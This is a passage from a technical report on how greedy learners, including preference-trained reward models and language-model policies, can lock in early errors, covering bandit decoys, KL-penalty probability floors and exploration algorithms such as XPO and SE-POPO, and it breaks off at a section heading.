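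Small changes also reduced the seller's losses in the straight-line example. In simulations, the greedy seller had lost the equivalent of 27 customers' revenue after 500 customers, and the loss kept growing. Harrison and colleagues then had the seller charge 0.50 whenever the probability of B was within 0.3 of two thirds. Over 2,000 customers, the loss was 4.1 customers' revenue. When they made 1.00 the experimental price, the loss was 144, because an experiment at that price can't distinguish the two curves. Unusual behaviour helps only if its results can separate the possibilities that the learner is confusing.

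Researchers have found similar failures in other problems where the learner chooses a single number. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) lists proofs by Lai and Robbins (1982) and Keskin and Zeevi (2018) for controlling systems with unknown parameters, and by den Boer and Zwart (2014) for pricing. These proofs show that the probability of failure is above zero but not how large it is, and they assume the learner starts with only one or two observations.

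### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In 1993, Fudenberg and Levine named a related idea in game theory *self-confirming equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each player has correct beliefs about everything that happens when the game is played. Players may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, but nobody has a reason to find out.

*Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2021) gives an example with two firms that make the same product at no cost. The market price is 2 minus total output, but the firms think it might instead be 4 minus three times total output. If they consider the two formulas equally likely, each firm does best by producing 0.5. Total output is then 1, and both formulas give a price of 1. The firms see the price they expected, so their beliefs don't change.

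A firm that knew the true formula would produce 0.75 while its rival produced 0.5. The price would fall to 0.75, and the firm's profit would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. Under the false formula, the price would fall to 0.25, so trying this once would give strong evidence about which formula was true. But each firm's current beliefs lead it to expect that trying this would lower its profit.

The market has another resting point, where both firms know the truth and produce two thirds each. Wu and colleagues prove that learning leads to the same beliefs from every starting point only if the players know the truth at every possible resting point. Otherwise, learning can be path dependent, meaning that where the players end up depends on where they began.

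Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, describe wrong beliefs due to a lack of experimentation as a hallmark of the literatures on bandits and self-confirming equilibrium. A learner can hold such beliefs without reasoning badly. The seller and the firms, for example, apply Bayes' rule correctly to everything they see.

### Decoys

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly which problems can trap a greedy learner. The learner has $K$ actions and a known, finite set $\mathcal F$ of possible reward functions, one of which, $f^*$, is true. Each action pays its true average reward, between 0 and 1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After some warm-up data, the learner repeats two steps:

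1. Choose the function in $\mathcal F$ that best fits all the rewards so far, by least squares.
2. Take the action that this function rates highest, and record the reward.

A *decoy* is a false reward function $f_{\text{dec}}$ whose favourite action $a_{\text{dec}}$ isn't truly the best, but which gives the correct value for that action:

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}})=f^*(a_{\text{dec}})<f^*(a^*),$$

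where $a^*$ is the truly best action. A problem is *self-identifiable* if learning the exact value of any suboptimal action is enough to prove that it is suboptimal. The two definitions are opposites, so a problem is self-identifiable exactly when $\mathcal F$ contains no decoy.

Take a walker with two possible gaits and two possible reward functions:

| | Stride | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 0.5 |
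| Decoy | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Under the decoy, shuffling is best and earns 0.5. Shuffling does earn 0.5 on average, so further shuffles can't help the learner tell the decoy from the true reward function. Its choice depends only on the strides the walker has already taken. If the warm-up contains a single stride, the learner picks the decoy when the reward for that stride is below 0.6, the midpoint between the decoy's value of 0.3 and the true average of 0.9. With this much noise, that happens 38% of the time. The walker then shuffles forever and earns an average of 0.4 less per round than it would by striding.

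A walker that starts with the right function can also get stuck. It strides and collects more rewards, but if the average reward from striding ever drops below 0.6, it switches to shuffling and never strides again. Counting these later failures, the chance of ending up stuck is about 64%. A bad average for shuffling would not do similar harm, because both functions predict the same reward for it.

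If the decoy's value for shuffling were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the problem would be self-identifiable, because a walker that shuffles for long enough sees an average of 0.5, which rules out the false function. This may take many rounds, since even after 400 shuffles the average has a standard error of 0.05, half the gap between 0.4 and 0.5. A run that stopped after 100 rounds could look as stuck as one with a true decoy, but its error would be budget-bound, not permanent.

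The main theorem of Slivkins and colleagues covers both cases. Let $\Gamma(f)$ be the smallest nonzero difference between $f$ and any other function in $\mathcal F$ on any action. In the self-identifiable version above, it is 0.1. If a problem is self-identifiable, then for any warm-up of $T_0$ rounds, the expected regret after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)]\le T_0+\Big(\frac{K}{\Gamma(f^*)}\Big)^2\cdot O(\log t).$$

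This regret is sublinear. If there is a decoy instead, and the warm-up contains one sample of each action, the learner has some probability $p_{\text{dec}}>0$ of choosing the decoy's favourite action in every later round. Its expected regret then grows in proportion to time:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)]\ge (t-T_0)\,p_{\text{dec}}\,\big(f^*(a^*)-f^*(a_{\text{dec}})\big).$$

In the proof of the positive half, the learner keeps taking a suboptimal action. The action's average reward gets close enough to its true value that any function with a different value for that action fits the data worse than $f^*$ does. The best-fitting function must therefore have the true value for the action. By self-identifiability, the action isn't the best one under that function, so the learner stops taking it.

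The proof of the negative half combines two unlucky events. First, during the warm-up, every action except the one the decoy rates highest gives a reward within $\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})/2$ of the decoy's prediction. Second, after the warm-up, the average reward of the highest-rated action always stays within the same distance of its true value, which equals the decoy's prediction. As long as both conditions hold, the decoy fits the data better than any other function, so the learner takes the highest-rated action and collects data on no other. The two conditions concern different actions, so they are independent, and each has a positive probability.

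That probability may be tiny, since the theorem only guarantees that it is at least $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2(f_{\text{dec}}))}$. With ten actions and a gap of 0.1, $K/\Gamma^2$ is 1,000, and a lower limit like $e^{-1000}$ has no practical importance. But the actual probability can be much higher than the limit. In the two-gait example, $K/\Gamma^2$ is about 5.6. If we set the unspecified constant in the exponent to 1, the guaranteed probability is 0.4%, while the actual chance of getting stuck is 64%. The theorem establishes which problems can trap a greedy learner, but other calculations or experiments are needed to find how often this happens.

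When greedy learning succeeds, it is mostly because the problem is easy. Slivkins and colleagues prove that in a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm succeeds if it stops taking an action once the data have established that action's value and shown it to be suboptimal. They describe such problems as intrinsically easy.

### How common decoys are

If actions share features, experience with one action might correct mistakes about others. Suppose the walker's posture is upright (+1) or stooped (−1), its speed is fast (+1) or slow (−1), and the true reward is 0.6 times posture plus 0.3 times speed. Walking upright and fast earns 0.9, while walking upright and slowly earns 0.3.

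A false reward function might give posture a weight of 0.2 and speed a weight of −0.1. Under it, the best gait is upright and slow, with a predicted reward of 0.3, which is also that gait's true reward. From its experience, the walker can learn only that the posture weight exceeds the speed weight by 0.3, which is true of many pairs of weights. Slivkins and colleagues construct such decoys for almost all problems in which reward is a weighted sum of features, by reversing the sign of the least important feature's weight.

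Decoys are just as common when the learner knows only that similar actions have similar rewards (a *Lipschitz* condition). For any suboptimal action with a positive reward, a decoy can keep that action's true reward and have the rewards of other actions fall with distance from it as steeply as the condition allows. The action then looks optimal, and the rewards the learner observes from taking it don't contradict this.

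Wrong reward estimates are easier to correct when the situation changes from round to round. In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees a context, such as a user's prompt, before picking an action, so even a fixed policy produces data on many combinations of features. If reward is a weighted sum of features, and each action's features vary enough across contexts to cover every direction, the policy's own data determine all the weights, and no decoy is possible. Even small random variations in the features are enough.

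Varying the prompts does not by itself correct a wrong reward estimate for a feature that appears only when the learner selects it. Suppose only one kind of answer includes a worked example, and the learner wrongly predicts that users dislike worked examples. If it always gives other kinds of answers, it will get no evidence about worked examples, however varied the prompts are.

| Reward structure | Does greedy learning work? |
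|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features, one fixed situation | Almost all problems have decoys |
| Similar actions have similar rewards, one fixed situation | Almost all problems have decoys |
| Weighted sum of features, sufficiently varied contexts | Yes |
| Weighted sum of features, one feature unique to a single action | Decoys can exist |
| Similar actions in similar contexts have similar rewards | Almost all problems have decoys |

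The guarantee needs both varied inputs and a simple reward function that lets the learner infer the value of distant actions. Language models see very varied prompts, but a neural reward model is more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, and its training does not guarantee how it will score answers unlike any in the data.

### From bandits to preference training

The learner in Slivkins and colleagues' analysis always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If it instead tried every action at some fixed minimum rate, evidence against any decoy would accumulate without limit. Many real policies fall between these two cases. For instance, a language model held close to a reference policy keeps some chance, possibly a very small one, of producing every answer the reference policy can produce.

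A slightly optimistic learner can still abandon the better of two actions for good. Banihashem and colleagues consider learners that add a bonus of up to $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ to an action's average reward, where $n$ is the number of times they have tried it. For any fixed $\eta$, the probability of this failure is at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$. Choosing at random within the same margin of uncertainty doesn't prevent it either. To avoid permanent failure, $\eta$ has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does in UCB1, a standard exploration algorithm.

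Slivkins and colleagues extend the result from finite to infinite sets of reward functions, provided that the number of actions is finite and the set includes every function sufficiently close to the decoy. The learner's estimate may then keep changing indefinitely while the action it ranks highest stays the same, so a neural reward model that is still changing isn't necessarily recovering from an early error.

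A larger set of possible reward functions can only add decoys. Neural networks can represent a very large set, but training doesn't select at random among the functions that fit the labels, so the size of the set alone doesn't show how vulnerable they are. Two networks could give shuffling the same score and striding very different scores, and only the network that scored striding lower would stop the walker from trying it. The theory doesn't cover how neural networks generalise, so it can't predict which score striding will get.

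If the set doesn't contain the truth, more exploration may not be enough. Esponda and Pouzo study learners in this position, whose beliefs settle on whatever best fits the data that their own behaviour generates. In one example, a worker doesn't realise that layoffs are more common when jobs are scarce, and so becomes too pessimistic about finding another job and accepts wages that are too low. The wrong assumption would distort the worker's conclusions even with unlimited data.

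Preference training differs most clearly from the theorem's setting in its feedback. Slivkins and colleagues extend their result to learners that see other information along with the reward, such as the whole path of an episode. A decoy must then match the truth on the full distribution of rewards and observations produced by the policy that is optimal under it. The learner picks the model under which its data are most likely. As before, it succeeds for any warm-up data if there is no decoy, and can get stuck permanently if there is one. But the extension explicitly excludes feedback that doesn't contain the reward, and in preference training the judge never reveals the reward.

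With comparisons, the natural counterpart of a decoy would be a reward function that correctly predicts the judge's answers on every pair the policy produces, and under which that policy is the best available. This condition is easier to meet than with numerical rewards. In the two-gait example, numerical rewards require the decoy to value shuffling at exactly 0.5. If the judge sees only pairs of equally good shuffles, a reward function that assigns 50 to shuffling and −50 to striding predicts the answers just as well. The proofs of Slivkins and colleagues don't extend to comparisons, but the weaker condition suggests that replacing rewards with comparisons makes lock-in easier.

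Preference training also has an advantage over a bandit learner, which has to repeat an action to learn more about it. If a walker's replay buffer still contains an old clip of a stride and the query rule selects it, the judge can compare that clip with new shuffles. The walker can then recover without striding again first.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) recounts the classic example of greedy failure, in which rewards are 0 or 1 and the learner tries each action once as a warm-up. If the better action yields 0 and the worse one yields 1, the learner never tries the better one again. More warm-up data helps, because the better action would have to yield 0 every time for the same thing to happen. If that action has a 60% chance of yielding 1, the probability of ten zeros in a row is about one in 10,000.

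Banihashem and colleagues show that this calculation greatly understates the risk, because the better action only needs a somewhat unlucky average. For $N_0$ initial samples of each action and a true gap of $\Delta$ between them, the probability of never trying the better action again is at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\,e^{-O(N_0\Delta^2)}.$$

When the two actions are nearly equal, the exponential factor stays close to a constant, so four times as much data only halves the bound on the risk, though the loss from each wrong choice is also small. Extra data helps much more when the gap is large. In the two-gait example, the chance of choosing the decoy straight after the warm-up is 38% with one stride, 17% with ten and 0.1% with a hundred. With 50 initial labels spread over many behaviours, preference training may compare any particular good behaviour only once or twice, or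 not at all.

Wrongly rejecting a good behaviour does less harm if there are many others like it. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021) explain in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* that greedy learning gets "free" exploration when it has many actions to choose from. If an action looked good by luck, its estimated reward soon falls as the learner keeps trying it, and the learner moves on to another. The learner will wrongly reject some excellent actions, but if there are enough of them, it is likely to keep one. Greedy learning is riskier when only one action is much better than the rest.

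## How staying close to a reference policy allows recovery, and how long it takes

A greedy learner that mistakes a decoy for the best action stops trying the others, so it never collects the evidence that would reveal its mistake. A language model trained with a KL penalty may give an underrated answer very rarely, but the answer's probability can't fall below a fixed floor as long as rewards are bounded and the reference policy doesn't change.

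### A floor under every answer

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Recall that the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by the constant $Z(x)$. The factor $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. $Z(x)$ is an average of these factors, weighted by the reference probabilities, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

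$$e^{-1/\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;e^{1/\beta}.$$

The bound applies to every reward function with values in this range, including badly wrong ones. If rewards span a range of $R$ instead of 1, the exponent becomes $R/\beta$.

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 10% of the time. With $\beta=1$, no error in the reward model can push that below 3.7%. With $\beta=0.1$, the floor is about one in 220,000. In both cases, the answer will eventually reappear, and keep reappearing, as long as the prompt keeps coming up. If its chance of appearing is at least $q$ in every round, the probability of not seeing it for $n$ rounds is at most $(1-q)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

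The floor on an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy, so an answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero. Most simulated walkers train without a reference policy, so they have no such floor.

### Greedy learning with a guarantee

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use this floor to prove that a greedy learner recovers. Their algorithm starts with the reference policy and repeats four steps:

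1. Draw a prompt, then one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask the judge which answer is better.
3. Refit the reward model to all comparisons so far, by maximum likelihood.
4. Compute the best policy for the new reward model under the KL penalty, and use it in the next round.

The algorithm is greedy because it treats the estimated rewards as correct and adds no bonus for uncertainty. Unlike the greedy bandit learner, it still samples its answers randomly.

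Regret here means the total shortfall in the KL-penalised objective over $T$ rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it satisfies

$$\text{Regret}(T)=O\!\left(e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\right).$$

$N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The *eluder dimension* $d$ measures how often a new comparison can still separate candidates that agreed on the earlier ones. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the set of candidates is finite and includes the true reward function (*realisability*). It also assumes the learner finds exactly the best-fitting candidate and the best policy under it.

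Permanent lock-in would add a constant loss in every round, so the total loss would grow faster than any logarithm. Under these assumptions, an early error can therefore delay learning but can't prevent it.

In the proof, the loss in each round is at most $1/\beta$ times the reward model's average squared error, measured on answers from a policy of the same exponential form. The floor limits how much rarer those answers can be in the collected data than under that policy, so a reward model that fits the data well must also be accurate on them.

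The factor that depends on $\beta$ can make the guarantee very weak. In the proof, this factor is $(4/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta+1}$, which is about 80 for $\beta=1$, 1.2 million for $\beta=0.2$ and 50 billion for $\beta=0.1$. Since the policy can lose at most 2 per round, the bound for $\beta=0.1$ is uninformative for at least a billion rounds. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence is necessary.

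They also ran simulations with six possible answers and prompts described by five numbers. Greedy learning converged about as fast as methods with exploration bonuses, with slightly higher total regret. That comparison used $\beta=1$, and further greedy runs used $\beta=1/2$ and $\beta=1/3$, so $e^{1/\beta}$ never exceeded about 20. The simulations don't cover the small values of $\beta$ at which the bound becomes loose.

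*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) improves the bound for judges whose preferences need not come from any reward function. In that setting, the earlier analysis had a term that grew like $e^{9/\beta}/\beta^3$. The new bound grows like $e^{3/\beta}/\beta$ and no longer contains the eluder dimension. It is still exponential in $1/\beta$, and for small enough $\beta$, algorithms with exploration bonuses have a better guarantee.

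A policy can have almost no regret under the penalised objective and still earn less reward than it could. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) converts the greedy bound into one for the unpenalised objective by adding up to $\beta D_{\text{ref}}$ per round, where $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the largest KL divergence of any candidate policy from the reference. With two answers worth 1 and 0, a reference policy that gives them equally often, and $\beta=1$, the best policy under the penalised objective gives the worse answer 27% of the time. Every run ends with this loss whatever its early labels were, so the loss isn't path dependence. A smaller $\beta$ reduces it but also lowers the floor on each answer's probability.

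### Finding the best answer

Developers often need the reward model only to rank the right answer first, for instance when they use it to pick one answer from several. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures regret as the reward lost by always using the top-ranked answer. For greedy online training with a fixed reference policy, the expected total regret stays below a constant however long training continues. Both answers in each comparison come from the current policy, so the result doesn't depend on drawing one from the reference.

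The theorem has three main conditions:

- The class of reward functions contains the true one.
- The class is *compact*, which roughly means that a finite number of its members can approximate all the rest.
- Under every reward function in the class, the best answer beats the second best by at least some fixed margin.

Under these conditions, any reward function that ranks a wrong answer first predicts the judge's choices between the reference policy's answers measurably worse than the true reward function does. The floor ensures that some of this difference remains in comparisons between the current policy's answers. The probability that such a function still fits best after $t$ comparisons therefore falls exponentially with $t$. These probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds, so the expected loss is also finite.

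The constant can be enormous. If rewards, measured relative to their average under the reference policy, lie between $-B$ and $B$, the bound for pairwise comparisons grows at least as fast as $e^{8B/\beta}$. With $B=1/2$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor alone exceeds $10^{17}$. Kang gets a bound without this factor when all comparisons come from the reference policy, because a wrong reward model then does not affect the data.

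The margin condition must also hold for every function in the class, so a reward model that can score all answers equally violates it. The reward model in Kang's simulation can do this, but it still learned quickly. In 50 runs at each of $\beta$ = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the top-ranked answer was almost always right well before round 100. So fast learning is possible without the full condition, at least when the floor is high.

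### A lower bound on the wait

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can take exponentially long to find a better answer. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a problem with two answers in which, with constant probability, every policy falls short of the best penalised objective by at least 1/8. This lasts for up to

$$T=\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. The better answer earns 1 and the other earns 1/2, and the reference policy gives the better one with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$.

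| $\beta$ | Reference probability of the better answer | Rounds covered by the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

This construction involves no judging errors. Online DPO samples both answers from the current policy, which starts out equal to the reference, so nearly every comparison pairs the worse answer with itself. Such a comparison gives every policy the same loss, so the reference remains one of the best fits. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the reference, the policy doesn't change until the better answer is sampled. There is a little over a one in three chance that this hasn't happened by the end of the period in the table.

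Drawing one answer from the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues do, wouldn't help here, because the two ways of sampling are identical as long as the current policy equals the reference. Their algorithm can therefore lose at least 1/8 per round for just as long, so some exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ is unavoidable for it. The exponent in the lower bound is much smaller than the one in their upper bound, so the true loss could lie anywhere in a wide range between them.

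The lower bound is consistent with the recovery guarantees. The better answer has a fixed, positive probability, so it will eventually appear if training continues, and the judge can then compare it with the other one. But with $\beta=0.01$ and a budget of a few thousand labels, it will probably never appear. This report therefore classes the failure as budget-bound rather than permanent.

The lower bound is also a worst case. Xie and colleagues choose a different reference policy for each $\beta$, and these policies give the better answer less often as $\beta$ gets smaller. If the reference policy gave both answers equally often, the first useful comparison would take two rounds on average to appear.

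### One wrong label

Even when the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, a single wrong label can delay recovery for a long time. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1 and answer B has a true reward of 0. The learner knows that one answer has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which, so it has two candidate reward functions. In the first comparison, the judge mistakenly picks B, which happens with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%, under the Bradley–Terry formula.

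The fitted rewards are now reversed. With a uniform reference policy, the next policy gives A with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{1/\beta}}.$$

Comparing A with A, or B with B, gives no information about which is better. If both answers come from the current policy, the chance of an A–B comparison is $2p(1-p)$, so the expected wait for one is $1/(2p(1-p))$ rounds. If one answer comes from the reference policy, the two answers differ half the time for any $p$, so the expected wait is two rounds, whatever the value of $\beta$.

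Now suppose the reference policy gives A only 1% of the time. The first A–B comparison comes after about 50 rounds, and if the judge labels it wrongly, A becomes even rarer. The table shows the expected number of rounds from that wrong label to the next A–B comparison.

| $\beta$ | Reference gives A 50%: both from policy | Reference gives A 50%: one from reference | Reference gives A 1%: both from policy | Reference gives A 1%: one from reference |
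|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 136 | 73 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 2 | 7,300 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 2 | 1.1 million | 100 |

With the uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$, a learner that draws both answers from its policy has a 91% chance of never comparing A with B in its next 1,000 labels. If the first label had been correct, it would be giving A almost every time. Xie and colleagues warn more generally that sampling both answers from the current policy can lead to too little exploration when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

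One more comparison usually isn't enough to correct the error. The judge has a 27% chance of picking B again, and even if it picks A, the labels are only tied at one each. If the learner keeps its current ranking until A has won more comparisons than B, it needs 4.3 further A–B comparisons on average before it switches to A. With $\beta=0.1$, this takes about 48,000 rounds if both answers come from the policy, and about nine if one comes from the uniform reference policy.

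The same mechanism makes a correct ranking stable. Once the learner prefers A, B becomes rare, so the judge has few chances to make a mistake that reverses the ranking. Reversals can still happen, but in the long run the judge picks A in 73% of A–B comparisons, and A's lead grows until the ranking stops changing.

Collecting more labels before the first policy update would make the initial error less likely. With nine A–B comparisons instead of one, the chance that most of them favour B falls from 27% to 6.5%. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a version of this idea, in which DPO collects a batch of comparisons from each policy before training the next. If the first batch is large enough relative to how poorly the reference policy covers the best policy, the second policy has better coverage, which makes the second batch more informative,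 and the improvement repeats with later batches. This converges much faster than drawing every batch from the reference policy. The guarantee covers a simple class of policies with linear scores. Within that class, online data collection can amplify early information as well as early mistakes, and a large first batch makes it more likely to amplify information.

### Exploring instead of waiting

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, reduces the wait by favouring policies that give answers not yet seen. In each round it draws one answer from the current policy and another, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy. It then chooses the policy that minimises

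$$\text{DPO loss}+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\alpha$ controls the strength of exploration. The second term falls when the policy gives less probability to the reference policy's answers. The DPO loss limits this by requiring the policy to remain consistent with the judge's choices. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore picks one that moves probability towards less familiar answers.

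This is a form of *optimism*, a standard principle in exploration. When the data leave the rewards uncertain, the policy acts as if the best plausible case were true. It then either earns a high reward, because that case is true, or collects the data needed to rule it out.

The extra term amounts to optimism because of how DPO relates reward to probability. An answer's reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is also the maximum of the penalised objective for that prompt. For a given reward, a lower probability of the answer therefore implies a higher maximum. A policy that gives familiar answers a low probability thus implies that a high value is available from other answers.

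The construction behind the lower bound allows only two policies, the reference policy and the best one. After the worse answer is compared with itself, both policies have the same DPO loss. The best policy hardly ever gives the worse answer, so the bonus breaks the tie in its favour, and XPO tries the better answer in the next round.

The bonus can also outweigh a wrong label. In the A–B example with the 1% reference and $\beta=0.1$, the wrong label makes the true reward function's loss exactly 1 higher than the reversed one's. Each time the reference policy supplies B, the bonus favours the policy that prefers A by about $5.4\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, around 20 such answers offset the label. The policy then starts to give A, and most of its comparisons with the reference's answers become informative.

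XPO comes within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best penalised objective after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$. The *coverability* $C_{\text{cov}}$ describes how well the best possible fixed source of data could cover all the policies under consideration, even if the reference policy covers them badly. With two answers it is at most 2, since a source that gives each answer half the time achieves this value. The bound on the number of rounds has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

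The bonus moves part of the difficulty from collecting data to computing the policy. It makes the objective non-convex, so an optimiser can stop at a policy that isn't the best one, and Xie and colleagues expect optimisation to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks. Their theorem assumes that the objective is solved exactly, that the policy class contains the best penalised policy, and that the log-ratios between policies in the class and the reference are bounded.

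### When one answer nearly always wins

XPO's guarantee still contains a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this factor to the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. When one answer is much better than the other, it wins nearly every time, so improving it further hardly changes how often it wins.

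Suppose the reference policy's answer gets a reward of 0 and two candidate answers get 8 and 9. The candidates beat the reference's answer in 99.97% and 99.99% of comparisons. Each candidate would need about 41,000 comparisons with the reference's answer for the difference in their win rates to be twice its standard error. Comparing the candidates directly would give equally strong evidence after about 15 comparisons, because the better one would win 73% of the time.

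In the A–B example, drawing one answer from the reference policy kept the underrated answer in the comparisons and cut the wait from 11,000 rounds to two. But once the policy is much better than the reference, doing this makes most comparisons uninformative.

SE-POPO, the algorithm by Chen and colleagues, addresses this by dividing training into about $R_{\max}$ intervals and replacing the source of the second answer only between intervals. In the first interval, the second answer comes from the reference policy. In each later interval, it comes from a random mixture of the previous interval's policies. The KL penalty always uses the original reference policy.

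SE-POPO also changes the bonus to be optimistic about how often the policy's answers will beat those of the second source, whereas XPO is optimistic about rewards. Within an interval, the learner finds a policy that beats the second source almost as often as the best policy would. If the best policy is far ahead, it would win nearly every comparison, so the new policy must win well over half. This corresponds to a reward improvement of at least a constant amount.

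After about $R_{\max}$ such improvements, the second source is good enough that the policy's answers are rarely far better. Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward is then at most $20R_{\max}$ times the shortfall in win rate. In previous analyses, this factor was exponential.

Their main theorem requires a number of comparisons proportional to $R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features. The corresponding factor for XPO is at least $e^{4R_{\max}}/\varepsilon^2$. At $R_{\max}=10$, the numerators are $10^7$ and more than $10^{17}$, though the constants omitted from both bounds could change the comparison. The theorem assumes that the class of reward functions contains the true one, that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and that the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is bounded. It also requires $\beta$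 to shrink as training gets longer.

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of second answer with an 8-billion-parameter language model and repeated rounds of ordinary DPO. Between the second and third rounds, the policy's win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when both answers came from the current policy, and from 86.8% to 89.4% when one came from the starting model. The direction fits their explanation, but the difference is small. They didn't plant any early errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how much reference answers help in the A–B example.

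### When the guarantees fail

A reference policy that changes during training can remove the floor on an answer's probability. If the latest policy becomes the new reference after each round in the A–B example with $\beta=1$, each round with reversed rewards divides the odds of A by $e$. The odds are 1 to 2.7 after one update, 1 to 7.4 after two and 1 to 22,000 after ten. If both answers come from the current policy, the chance of an A–B comparison falls so fast that the sum of these chances over all future rounds is finite. Multiplying the chances of having no A–B comparison in each round gives a 41% probability that the judge never compares A with B again. With a fixed reference and the same $\beta$, the expected wait for a comparison was 2.5 rounds. Continuing to draw one answer from the original reference policy would prevent this lock-in, even if the KL penalty used the newer reference.

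Unbounded rewards have a similar effect. After one comparison that B won, widening the fitted reward gap between B and A always makes the data more likely, so an unrestricted reward model has no finite best fit. With $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 5 would divide the odds of A by $e^{50}$. DPO has the same problem, because its loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the policy makes the losing answer rarer. The theorems avoid this by assuming bounded rewards or bounded log-ratios. In practice, developers would have to enforce a bound, such as by stopping training early.

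If the reward model can't express the true reward, as with the walker's reward model, whose only input was torso height, the judge will still occasionally see neglected answers, but the extra labels may not correct the ranking. All three recovery theorems, and those for XPO and SE-POPO, rule out such cases by assuming some form of realisability.

The proofs also assume that each fit is exact. In practice, a neural network is trained for a limited number of gradient steps and may end at a policy that isn't the best one for its reward model. Such a policy can give an answer a probability below the floor. The software that generates answers may lower that probability further. Many programs discard the least likely words at each step, which reduces the probability of some answers to zero even if the trained model would occasionally give them.

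## Which behaviours are shown to people, and when

Even if a policy still occasionally produces an underrated behaviour, the reward model learns nothing from it until a judge sees it, and judges see very little of what the policy does. In a common setup for Walker Walk, for example, the policy takes 20,000 steps between feedback sessions, enough for 400 clips of 50 steps. A session of ten pairwise queries shows the judge at most 20 of them, or 5%. Whether later feedback corrects an early error therefore depends partly on how the program picks clips and spreads its queries over training.

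### Choosing labels from a fixed pool

In *active learning*, which researchers have long studied, the learner starts with a few labelled items and a large, fixed pool of unlabelled ones, and repeatedly chooses which item a person should label next. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the item whose label the learner is least sure of. This avoids labelling items that the learner already gets right, but it also skips items that the learner confidently gets wrong.

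Sanjoy Dasgupta discussed the resulting *sampling bias* in *Two Faces of Active Learning* (2011). A learner can become confident after a few labels and then never query the region that would prove it wrong. Suppose a program sorts walking clips into good and bad by stride length alone, using a single cutoff. The clips, with invented numbers, fall into these groups:

| Stride length (cm) | Share of clips | Correct label |
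|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 45% | Bad |
| 30–35 | 5% | Good |
| 50–55 | 2.5% | Bad |
| 55–60 | 2.5% | Good |
| 90–100 | 45% | Good |

If the first six clips to be labelled are chosen at random, there is a 53% chance that they all come from the two large groups. In that case, the learner puts its cutoff about halfway between those groups, near 50. It queries the nearest clip, which has a stride of 50 and is labelled bad, so it classifies all shorter strides as bad too. Its next queries move the cutoff to 55, where it stays. The learner now misclassifies the clips between 30 and 35, which are 5% of the total, and it doesn't query them because they are far from the cutoff. A cutoff of 20 would misclassify only 2.5% of clips.

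How long this lasts depends on the size of the pool. Out of 1,000 clips, about 50 have strides between 50 and 60. Once the learner has queried them all, the nearest remaining clip has a stride of 35, so it starts querying the neglected group. With a million clips, that takes about 50,000 queries, so the effect ends only if the query budget is large enough. With an endless supply of new clips near the cutoff, the learner never reaches that group.

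Uncertainty sampling can also find a missing group quickly, if the group lies where the learner is unsure. Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, placed four clusters of points at the corners of a square. The upper two belonged to one class and the lower two to the other, but the first 50 labels came only from two diagonally opposite corners. A straight boundary between those two corners runs through the other two, so the learner was least certain about the unlabelled clusters and queried them more often.

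### Starting from a biased set

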